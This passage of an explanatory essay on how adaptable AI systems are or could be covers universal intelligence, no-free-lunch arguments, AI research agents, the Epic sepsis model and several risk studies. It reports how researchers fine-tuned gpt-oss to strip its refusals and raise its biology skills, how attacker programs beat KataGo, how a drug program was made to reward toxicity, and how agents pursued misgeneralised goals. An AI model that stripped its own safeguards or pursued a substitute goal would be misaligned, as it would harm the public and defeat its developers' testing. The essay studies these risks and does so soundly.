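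None of these tests measures whether learning lasts. Later levels of an ARC-AGI-3 game build on earlier ones, so a model has to remember what it learned within the game, but its score does not depend on remembering anything from earlier games. On Hendrycks and colleagues' checklist, GPT-5 scored zero for storing new memories. Astra's 99.9% does not show whether OpenAI has since solved that problem.

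## How adaptable a superintelligent system could be

Nobody can test how well a superintelligence would adapt, because none exists. Estimates have to come from mathematical theory, from arguments about the limits on any learner, and from how well current AI systems do the work of building new ones.

### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, has a formal version with a highest possible score. It therefore gives a theoretical ceiling on adaptability. The universal intelligence of an agent is:

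Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

π is the agent, a rule that takes the whole history of observations, rewards and actions and gives the probability of each possible next action. μ is an environment, a similar rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward. E is the set of all environments that follow computable rules and never pay out a total reward of more than 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.

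The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for every extra bit of description. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has 1/1,048,576. Legg and Hutter justify this with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. For example, most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 gives the same four numbers for k = 1 to 4, but gives 58 for k = 5. Both answers are consistent with the data, so choosing between them requires another criterion, such as simplicity.

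Speed of learning affects the score through V. In one of Legg and Hutter's environments, an agent earns rewards only by alternating between "up" and "down", and the available reward halves every turn. An agent that alternates from the start collects 1/4 in total, while one that earns its first reward on turn 10 collects 1/512. Computing power has no effect on the score. Legg and Hutter consider it either superfluous or wrong to include resource limits in a definition of intelligence. They write that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call the rat more intelligent for having a smaller brain.

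### AIXI

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter defined, has the highest possible score. It starts by treating every environment μ in E as possible, with a weight of 2^(−K(μ)). After each observation, it lowers the weight of environments in which that observation was unlikely. Before each action, it considers every possible future in every remaining environment and chooses the action with the highest expected reward.

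A game from Legg and Hutter's paper can illustrate, on a tiny scale, how AIXI would adapt. A player wins by correctly guessing how many of two tossed coins will land heads. Suppose an agent considers only two possibilities, fair coins (probability 8/9) and coins that always land heads (1/9). A guess of one head wins with probability 8/9 × 1/2, or about 0.44, and a guess of two wins with probability 8/9 × 1/4 + 1/9, or about 0.33, so the agent guesses one. Both coins then land heads. Fair coins do this a quarter of the time, so the probability that they are fair drops to 2/3. A guess of two now wins with probability 1/2 and a guess of one with probability 1/3, so the agent changes its guess after one round. AIXI would make the same kind of calculation over infinitely many environments, including ones that respond to its actions.

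AIXI starts with no knowledge of its particular environment and only assumes that simpler environments are more likely, so nearly all its success comes from adapting. Legg and Hutter cite a proof that its performance converges to the best possible in any environment where a general agent can do this.

Nobody can build AIXI or calculate an agent's exact score, because both depend on K, which is incomputable for the same reason as the terms in Chollet's formula. Even if K were known, working through every possible future would be computationally infeasible. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes the measure as "only asymptotically computable", meaning a calculation can approach the true value without ever establishing how close it is. As a practical substitute, Legg and Hutter suggested generating random programs, treating them as environments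 and testing agents on a sample.

The ceiling also depends on the programming language used to measure K. Switching languages changes each environment's weight by at most a constant factor, but that can reverse the ranking of two agents. Legg and Hutter expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, though they had no complete solution.

The other is the preference for simplicity. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects its use of Occam's razor. Under this preference, an agent could get most of its score from toy environments with very short descriptions, while running a hospital, which would take a very long description, would count for almost nothing. Legg and Hutter themselves suspected that humans, whose brains are largely specialised for processing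 information from human senses, might not score much higher than some learning algorithms.

### No free lunch

If every possible problem counts equally, no learner does better on average than any other on cases it has not seen. This is the "no free lunch" theorem, which has versions for learning and for search.

Suppose there are three inputs, each with a label of 0 or 1, so there are eight ways to label them. A learner sees the labels of the first two inputs and guesses the third. One learner, "Repeat", guesses that the third label matches the second, and another, "Reverse", guesses that it differs.

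| Labels seen | Possible third labels | Repeat guesses | Reverse guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each row covers two of the eight labellings, one for each possible third label. Any guess is right for one and wrong for the other, so both learners are right in four of the eight cases. The same is true of AIXI and of a learner that always guesses 0.

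Now suppose that in some world the labels never switch twice, which rules out 0, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 1. Repeat is right in four of the remaining six cases and Reverse in only two. Repeat is the better learner in this world because its built-in assumption matches how the labels behave.

The theorem therefore rules out a superintelligence that is the best learner for every conceivable problem, but almost all of those problems have no pattern to learn. With 30 inputs, there are more than a billion possible binary labellings, and fewer than one in a thousand can have a description shorter than 20 bits, because there are too few descriptions that short. The tasks people care about take place in one physical world, where objects persist and effects usually follow their causes in regular ways. A learner that exploited this shared structure could outperform other learners on every task anyone wanted done,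 and do worse only on problems nobody would pose. AIXI gets its advantage the same way, by giving more weight to simpler environments.

### LeCun and Hassabis

The theorem came up in a public argument in December 2025. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he argued that human intelligence is highly specialised and only appears general. He gave the example of chess, which people play badly compared with computers because human memory cannot hold enough possible sequences of moves.

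Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that, because of the no-free-lunch theorem, any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kind of thing it learns. But he claimed that brains and large AI models are approximately Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer, and could in theory learn anything computable. He also used the chess example to support his own view, saying he was impressed that people had invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

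Neither argument settles how adaptable a system can be. A laptop with unlimited memory could run any program, but this does not make it a good learner. Hassabis's argument concerns what a system could learn eventually, but adaptability also depends on the time and resources that learning takes. LeCun's example shows that people play chess poorly compared with machines, but they can still learn it, along with thousands of other activities that evolution never prepared them for.

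Although LeCun objects to the word "general", he says in the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) that he has no doubt machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains, including science. He doubts that language models will get there. Fortune (2026) reported in January that he and Hassabis had both said at Davos that such models were not a path to human-level intelligence. However, the phrase it quotes from Hassabis, "nowhere near", describes how far today's systems are from that level and leaves open whether they could reach it. The Decoder later reported that LeCun defines intelligence as solving new problems without prior training. GPT-6 Astra's success at unfamiliar games is some evidence that language models can do this, unless OpenAI had trained it on similar games.

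### The case for specialists

LeCun also co-authored the paper by Goldfeder and colleagues, which proposes replacing AGI as a goal with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). An SAI could adapt to exceed humans at any task they can do, and to do useful tasks they cannot. SAI is measured by how fast a system acquires new skills.

Goldfeder and colleagues expect superintelligence to come from specialists. They argue from the no-free-lunch theorem that a method succeeds by fitting its problem, so a system that concentrates on one task should outdo a system that covers many. They also argue that energy is finite, so a system that divides it among an endless list of tasks will have almost none for each. Biologists describe a similar trade-off in generalist species, which have traits suited to several environments but never the ideal combination for one. As an example of successful specialization,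 Goldfeder and colleagues cite AlphaFold, which greatly improved the prediction of protein structures with a design and training data chosen for that problem. They also note the risk of negative transfer between unrelated tasks.

These arguments do not show that a broad learner must do worse than specialists. The theorem concerns all conceivable problems, and the argument about energy depends on the assumption that every task needs a separate share. Suppose that 100 tasks all require understanding English, which takes 50 units of computing to learn, and that each task then takes 1 more unit. A hundred specialists trained from scratch would need 5,100 units, while one broad learner would need 150. The saving disappears if the tasks have nothing in common, but the research on pretraining found that many tasks do overlap.

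Goldfeder and colleagues also use the energy argument to reject Legg and Hutter's definition as infeasible, arguing that no finite system could be strong in every computable environment. But an agent doesn't need to be strong in all of them to score highly, because the weights in the formula shrink so quickly that a finite, though enormous, set of environments accounts for nearly the whole score.

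AlphaFold shows that specialisation can work very well, but it did not compete against a broad system with equal resources. The evidence from other systems is mixed. AlphaZero needed a separate network for each game, but on ARC-AGI-2 the general-purpose GPT-5.6, a far larger model, easily outscored NVARC's specialised entry.

Goldfeder and colleagues also make an exception for a system that develops specialised parts of its own. A superintelligence could easily have such parts, so their argument suggests that a broad system would use specialised parts, not that it would lose to separate specialists. Their definition even requires breadth, because a system that can learn to beat humans at any human task is a very broad learner, even if each of its skills is narrow.

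Their doubts about language models are a separate matter. One of them concerns errors that build up over a long task. If a model has a probability e of going wrong at each step, its chance of completing n steps correctly is:

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

With an error rate of 1% per step, a model would complete 100 steps correctly about 37% of the time, and 1,000 steps about 0.004% of the time. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects one. Reasoning models often notice and correct mistakes, so the calculation overstates how often they would fail.

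LeCun's preferred alternative is a "world model", which predicts how a situation would change if the system took a given action. A system with a good world model could test plans internally and act sensibly in new situations without further training. LeCun and Manyika stress that such a model has to leave out most details. The ideal gas law, for example, predicts the pressure of a gas from its temperature and volume and ignores the positions of individual molecules. But learning what to ignore is hard, and LeCun says learning from video has proved much harder than learning from text.

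### A process that builds specialists

In Drexler's alternative, "comprehensive AI services", AI systems automate the work of AI developers and build a new specialist system whenever someone needs one, so no single system has to learn every task. He equates general intelligence with a general ability to develop new capabilities.

Suppose a water company wants to find leaks from the pressure readings in its pipes. One service would turn the request into a defined task, and others would choose a design, collect data, train a model, test it and release it. The finished leak detector might never learn anything again. If the company later wanted to forecast demand, the same services would build a second system. The development process is the adaptable part, and we would measure its adaptability by how quickly and cheaply it turns a request into a working product.

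The process could also improve itself, because it can build the tools used to build AI. Drexler expects this to speed up AI development without any system having to modify itself. People could still set the goals and monitor the results, which he argues need not slow the basic research.

Developing a separate product for each task fits the no-free-lunch theorem well, since each product can have assumptions suited to its own task. This approach is less suited to tasks that arise without warning, because developing a product requires gathering data, training and testing. A language model can pick up a new rule from three examples in seconds. A robot that found an unfamiliar valve while repairing a burst main could not wait for a new product trained to handle it.

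Drexler's model also still requires breadth, but in the services that build other systems. To build a good leak detector, those services would need enough knowledge of pipes to choose the right data and recognise a misleading test result. A process that could do this for any task would be a very broad learner. Drexler accepts that his model and the usual picture of AGI organise similar functions in different ways, which leaves open whether his arrangement would be safer.

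### AI systems that do AI research

How far developers can automate this process depends on how well AI systems can do AI research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites several experiments in which agents beat human experts at tasks with a clear score, such as speeding up the training of a small language model. It also cites OpenAI's claim in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved the company's researchers several weeks.

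Research without a fixed score is harder to judge. Some developers have submitted AI-written papers to conferences, and in 2025 one of three papers by a system called AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold for a workshop. But developers can submit many papers and report only the successes, and reviewers are inconsistent. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers, the results implied that about half the accepted papers would have been rejected if they were reviewed again.

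Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect distribution shift, a difference between training conditions and conditions in use, in models that work with tables of data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, extra credit for computing hardware and full web access.

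The authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing crashing machines. However, the researchers had to fix one software fault, extend the deadline and ask for a clearer rewrite. Nine of 11 collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they could not resolve, but the agents did better than expected on this point.

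The agents' judgement was much worse. They began with sensible ideas, similar to those the human authors had first tried, but dropped them after small, weak tests. The agent working on personas had set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents used less than half of their budget for the model. When AI reviewers criticised the research design, the agents added caveats to their claims but did not change the design.

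Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software and saw nearly all the same failures. Two papers are still a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work and may have favoured their own approach. Companies have also released stronger models since. But *Into the Unknown* (2026), a newer benchmark from October, had similar results. It has agents write a follow-up to a scientific paper in a direction that a scientist has chosen. The agents readily produced work that looked like a paper, but none of it met the scientists' standard.

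These failures are less damaging to Drexler's model than they may seem, because building a leak detector is mostly engineering towards a measurable goal, which the agents did well. Inventing a better kind of learning algorithm may depend more on the judgement they lacked. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of each kind of work leading AI companies do, and predictions of rapid self-improvement depend heavily on the answer.

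The agents' judgement might also improve with training. The AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human authors later found, so developers could perhaps use such reviews as a reward in reinforcement learning. This would work only if the reviewers could recognise good research, and the experiment cannot show whether they could, because both papers were bad and the reviewers might have rejected any paper.

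### Limits that faster learning may not remove

A system that learned and reasoned extremely fast would still have to wait for some of its evidence. If a project needs t years of thinking and w years of waiting for experiments, and a system thinks s times as fast as people do, the project takes:

total time = t / s + w

Suppose developing a drug takes two years of thinking and eight years of trials. A system that thought 1,000 times as fast would finish in just over eight years, saving about 20% of the time. It could save more by choosing better experiments, running several at once or replacing some with simulations. LeCun and Manyika discuss a case in which researchers trained a neural network on a detailed simulation of a small cube of space, then used it to make much larger simulations of the early universe practical. But a simulation is only as accurate as the equations or data behind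 it, and in LeCun's account of science, researchers check a model's predictions against the real world.

Observation alone may not be enough either, because a system can learn what tends to happen by watching but often has to intervene to find out what causes it. LeCun gives the example of babies who repeatedly throw toys from a highchair and watch them fall. Intervention is not always necessary, since astronomers learn how planets move by observing them, but a medical researcher usually has to treat some patients and not others to find out whether a treatment works.

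Data can also be too scarce for any learner. Suppose a coin lands heads either 50% or 51% of the time. Even a perfect reasoner would need about 27,000 tosses to tell which with 95% reliability. Similarly, if a drug has a very small effect, no amount of intelligence could reliably detect it from a trial of 100 patients. LeCun suggests making up for scarce results by pretraining on data from other sources, but this helps only as far as those data bear on the same question.

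Some problems are too large to solve by checking every possible solution. A salesman who wants the shortest round trip through 10 cities has 181,440 routes to compare, and with 20 cities there are about 60 million billion. Clever methods can avoid checking every route and often find a very good one quickly, but all known methods that guarantee the best route for any number of cities can take enormously more work as that number grows. A superintelligence might face the same obstacle, though for most purposes a very good route would be enough.

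Some mistakes would also destroy a learner before it could learn from them. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each one. The player wins the note by saying yes and loses it by saying no, so by the thirteenth note any intelligent player will say yes. But the man has decided in advance to shoot anyone who says yes to the thirteenth. A player not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say no and survive, while an ideal learner with the same evidence would say yes and be shot.

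## Dangers that do not depend on adaptability

An AI system can do serious harm without learning anything new. It may be very good at one dangerous task, or it may keep making the same mistake after conditions have changed.

### Skill at one harmful task

Drug designers need to know which molecules are poisonous so that they can avoid them, but the same knowledge could help someone who wanted a poison. In *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, Sean Ekins, head of the American company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, recounts that its researchers had never considered this until the organisers of a Swiss arms-control conference asked them how someone might misuse their technology.

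A drug company's program invents molecules, and other models predict what each one would do in the body. The program normally penalises predicted toxicity, but for a study published in 2022, Urbina and colleagues made it reward toxicity instead. In less than six hours, on the company's own server, it generated 40,000 molecules that met their threshold. Some were known chemical weapons, and the models predicted that some of the new ones would be even more toxic.

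The program needed very little adaptability for this, because people chose the new goal and the models' existing ability to predict toxicity was as useful for that goal as for the old one.

King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) notes that nobody made any of the molecules, so the study does not show that the new molecules would be as toxic as predicted, or that anyone could produce or use them. Such predictions tend to be less reliable for unfamiliar molecules, so a search for extreme scores may find molecules that are less toxic than predicted as well as real poisons. Von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, called the fear unreasonable because the world already has plenty of chemical weapons. That is a good reason to doubt that a longer list of candidates adds much danger, but it leaves open whether such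 programs could help people who lack the knowledge to design a weapon themselves.

Specialised biological tools, which can design proteins or predict the effects of mutations, raise a similar problem. In a survey, RAND, a research organisation, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, found 1,131 such tools and assessed 57 of the most advanced for possible misuse (Zakaria, 2026, *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*). RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that 13 of the 57 (23%) received a "red" rating, which indicates high concern, and 15 received an "amber" rating. The remaining 29 needed no immediate action.

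More than 60% of the red-rated tools are open source, so their developers cannot recall them. But the ratings measure what a tool could contribute to misuse, not whether anyone has misused it. The 23% also applies only to the advanced tools the researchers selected, not to all 1,131. Most of these had appeared in the 18 months before the research, though NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, described progress in spring 2026 as steady and incremental.

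Misusing these tools still takes considerable skill. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, explains that many advanced tools require expertise in both biology and computing. Users have to choose a suitable tool, prepare its inputs, write code and interpret technical results. They would then have only a design, and turning it into a working biological agent would take laboratory skills the software does not supply. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* judged that scientific novices were unlikely to use the tools successfully.

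The need for experts to operate narrow biological tools is a partial safeguard that general-purpose systems could weaken. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* that agents built on language models could carry out initial interactions with such tools. This falls well short of completing a project, but it suggests that a narrow tool may become more dangerous when a more adaptable system can operate it.

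### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak opponents

A narrow system can also do harm by failing, especially under distribution shift, when conditions differ from those in its training. Researchers can study such failures safely in games. KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, learned largely by playing against itself and plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs that beat KataGo without playing Go well.

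Researchers kept the weights of KataGo, a Go-playing AI, fixed and trained another network, the attacker, only on games against it. The attacker could run KataGo's network to predict its replies. The first attacker learned to trick KataGo into ending the game while KataGo was behind on points, and won 99.9% of games when KataGo chose its moves without searching ahead. Training this attacker took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

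The researchers then added a rule to KataGo that blocked the trick, and trained a second attacker, which found a different weakness. In Go, a player captures stones by surrounding them. This attacker lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then captured the whole ring. It won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search. When KataGo ran 4,096 simulations before each move, enough to make it much stronger than the best human players, the attacker still won 95.7% of games. It won 72% against a KataGo that lacked the added rule but ran 10 million simulations per move.

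Both attackers lose to human amateurs. Human experts have learned the ring strategy and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

KataGo's repeated losses come from too little adaptability. A person who lost a ring of stones this way would probably watch for rings in the next game. KataGo's weights do not change between games, so it can keep losing in the same way, although more search makes the blunder less common.

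KataGo's developer tried to correct the weakness by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. The improved program never lost to the original attacker. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then fine-tuned that attacker against the improved program, using 8% of the computing power that had gone into the defence. The attacker's win rate rose to 92%.

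They also tried an arms race. Over nine rounds, they trained KataGo to beat the latest attacker and then trained the attacker to beat the new KataGo. The final KataGo could beat the attackers from all earlier rounds but was still vulnerable to new ones:

| KataGo version | Attacker | KataGo's simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ring positions, December 2023 | New trick without rings | 512 | 91% |
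| Trained on more positions, May 2024 | New ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Attacker trained separately | 512 | 81% |

The defences helped somewhat, as attackers won less often when KataGo searched heavily than the original ring attack had. But most of the successful attacks were variants of the ring that differed in size, position or the arrangement of stones inside it. People find these differences minor and can defend against all the variants about equally easily. Despite training on many examples, KataGo had learned to handle particular rings without learning the general idea.

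Tseng and colleagues also trained a Go program with a different type of neural network, and ring attacks beat it too. They suspect self-play is the problem, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never explore the positions that would expose its mistakes.

### A sepsis model in hospitals

Failures outside games can affect people who do not know that an AI system is involved. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, an American supplier of hospital software, sold a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes the model's first version as having "static coefficients", meaning that the weight of each measurement never changed.

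In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on the records of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They measured its accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63.

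Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, and that Epic disputed the study. The model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of them had sepsis. In 1,000 hospital stays, about 70 patients would have sepsis. The model would raise nearly 200 alerts, of which about 23 would be correct, and it would miss the other 47 or so cases.

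Distribution shift was probably only one cause. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, blames the data that Epic used to develop the model. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened. The model therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, which is less useful than predicting sepsis that they might miss. A model that adapted perfectly to each hospital's billing codes would still have had this fault.

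A later comparison gives clearer evidence of shift. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covered 227,091 hospital visits across four American health systems and used one definition of sepsis throughout. The AUC of the model's first version ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Since the model and the definition stayed the same, the difference must have come from the patients, each hospital's practices or the data it recorded.

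The 2026 study was mainly about Epic's second version, which each health system had fine-tuned on its own past patients before use. The second version outperformed the first at all four health systems, with AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92. To compare false alarms, the researchers set the alert threshold at each health system so that the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases. Of the patients it then flagged, 13% to 26% had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the first version.

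Hospitals still needed different alert thresholds. Catching 60% of cases required a threshold score of 14 out of 100 at Michigan but 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so Michigan would have missed many more cases if it had copied Emory's threshold. The figures also leave out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arrival, before a blood count was available. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases.

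### Whether more adaptability would help

Fine-tuning at each hospital probably helped the second sepsis model, but the study cannot show by how much, because none of the four health systems used the new model without fine-tuning. Epic had also changed the type of model and corrected problems with the first version's data. KataGo is better evidence that further training can correct a known error, because after that training it stopped losing to an attacker that had almost always beaten it.

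Neither system learned while in use. Developers collected data, trained a new version and then released it. A system that updated itself continuously could respond sooner, but its behaviour could also drift away from what its developers had tested.

One way this could happen is through forgetting, as in Zweiger and colleagues' experiment with repeated updates. KataGo avoided forgetting in the arms race because its training data still included games from every earlier round. But a system that learned only from its latest cases might become worse at recognising a rare disease during a long period without any cases of it.

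A system's own actions can also distort the data it learns from. Suppose a sepsis model raises a false alarm, and a doctor responds by ordering a blood culture and antibiotics. Some definitions of sepsis treat those orders as a sign of suspected infection, so if the patient's organs are failing for another reason, the records will show sepsis. A model trained on these records would learn that its false alarm was correct and raise more like it. Conversely, if an alert leads to treatment that stops an infection before it damages any organs, the records may show no sepsis, and the model would learn to ignore the signs that triggered the alert.

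Wong and colleagues (2026) checked for the first of these effects because it could have made the model look more accurate than it was. They found no significant change in the recorded rate of sepsis after the new model was introduced, so the effect was probably small. However, they write that there is no standard solution to drift caused by changes in clinicians' behaviour. Such drift affects fixed models too, but a model that learned continuously could build the distortion into its weights.

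Users can also teach a system bad behaviour on purpose. In 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned partly from its conversations on Twitter. Within a day, users had got it to post racist messages, and Microsoft withdrew it. Some of the worst messages came from a feature that repeated what users typed, so Tay is weaker evidence of drift than people often assume. Systems in public use provide little other direct evidence, because developers usually keep the weights fixed after release.

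Whether continued learning would correct more errors than it caused therefore depends largely on the feedback. A Go program gets a definite result for each game, although KataGo's training shows that this may not be enough to learn the general lesson from a loss. A sepsis model, however, has to learn from records that its own alerts have influenced.

The trade-off between the two approaches also matters for rules on medical devices that change in use. Developers can get some of the benefits of both by training updates separately and testing each one before release, but errors then persist until users install the update. Epic released its second sepsis model in 2022, but by its own count, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first in August 2025.

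## How adaptability can add to danger

A system that adapts easily has different weaknesses from a fixed one such as KataGo. People can give it new abilities after its developers have tested it, and it can use its skills in situations where its training no longer keeps it doing what its developers intended.

### Abilities that arrive after testing

Before releasing a model, developers test it on a sample of tasks. Passing these tests is only limited evidence that the model is safe, even on similar tasks. If a harmful behaviour never appears in 300 independent trials, testers can be about 95% confident that it occurs less than 1% of the time, because 0.99^300 is roughly 0.05. A model that answers ten million requests a day could still misbehave on almost 100,000 of them. Users also give models tasks that no tester thought of. This is a small problem for a chess program, which can only receive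 chess positions, but a large one for a language model, which accepts any written request.

A model may also become more capable after its developers have tested it. A better harness can raise its performance, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3, and fine-tuning can add to its abilities. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can monitor or refuse fine-tuning. It loses that control if it releases the weights, because anyone can download them and the company can't recall the copies.

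OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) accepts that testing an open-weight model should include the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify it. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity before its release. They assumed an attacker who had strong technical skills, could collect specialised data and could spend at least a million dollars on computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

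The researchers first removed the model's refusals, using reinforcement learning that rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and to answer specialist questions, including some about errors in laboratory procedures. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find hidden text.

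The biology scores rose substantially. On one set of written questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version passed the expert baseline of about 20%. The fine-tuned version fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even though the researchers had created training data to address that weakness. On OpenAI's biology tests, it beat the company's o3 model by one point on one test and did worse on the rest. On four tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it averaged about the same as o3 and three to five points more than DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, with browsing.

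Training in cybersecurity improved the model's score on professional-level challenges only slightly, and the gain was within the margin of error. In simulated networks that required a chain of steps, every model scored 0% without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach too soon. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker might accept that many attempts when searching a private copy of software for flaws, but hundreds of failures on a live system would probably attract attention.

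OpenAI released gpt-oss after concluding that the fine-tuned model did not reach its "High" risk level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The experiment suggests that an attacker cannot add just any ability to a capable model with a little training. Part of the gain in biology came from removing refusals, which exposed knowledge the model already had, and part came from the browser. The original model had never refused the cybersecurity tasks and made little use of the browser, so neither change helped much there. But a safety test of the released version alone would have been badly misleading, because it would have recorded a zero where a modified copy outscored experts.

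Wallace and colleagues list several reasons they may have underestimated a determined attacker. Their training data was fairly small and included no real, previously unknown software flaws, and their harness was simple. They also did not pretrain the model further on the biology text that OpenAI had filtered out. The filtering may have mattered less than expected, though, because gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model that was trained on twice as much biology-related data.

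This method is the best reply to the worry about later modification, because a developer can modify the model as an attacker would and measure the result first. The reply weakens over time because the weights remain available while training methods and harnesses improve. A result from August 2025 estimates what attackers could do then, and it doesn't cover the stronger open-weight models that companies have released since.

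Comparing a new model with existing ones can also hide a gradual increase in danger. OpenAI gave weight to whether gpt-oss was much more dangerous than open-weight models people could already download. If ten successive releases each raised a dangerous ability by three points, each would seem only slightly more dangerous than the one before, but together they would add 30 points. Wallace and colleagues raise this problem themselves and recommend that developers also consider the absolute level of risk.

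### The right skills and the wrong goal

A model can keep its abilities in a new situation and use them for something its developers did not intend. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations. The best known of these uses a simple video game called CoinRun.

The player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. *CoinRun* (2023), which followed the same procedure, reports training for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels. This variety taught the agent to handle new levels.

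Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the enemies skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The reward had been correct throughout training, but going right had earned as much as getting the coin in every training level. Nothing therefore favoured the intended goal, and going right was probably easier to learn.

The researchers made the wall at the end passable to find out more precisely what the agent was pursuing. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through every time, so its goal was not to reach the wall. Another part of the system, which estimates future reward, gave its highest values just before the wall, so the two parts had learned different substitutes for the coin.

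Other games produced similar failures. An agent that had learned to find a yellow line in a maze later chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Its training had not determined whether colour or shape mattered. In another game, an agent earned rewards only for opening chests, which required keys. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where collecting every key made sense. When tested in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected keys it had no use for before opening the last chests.

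These agents were not merely incompetent, and Langosco and colleagues offer a formal way to tell the difference. Write τ for the path an agent takes. Goal misgeneralisation has occurred if the agent earns little reward and

p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)

on average. The left side is the probability of that path under a range of possible goals, and the right side is its probability under a range of mechanisms that pursue no goal. In a very small grid world, the researchers calculated a 99.99% probability that an agent which walked to the goal's old location was pursuing a goal. For an agent that got stuck when its starting point moved, the figure was about 7%. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

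Langosco and colleagues suggest that an agent that keeps its skills but pursues the wrong goal may be more dangerous than one that has lost its skills, which can only cause accidents. The skilled agent can use all its abilities to reach a very bad outcome.

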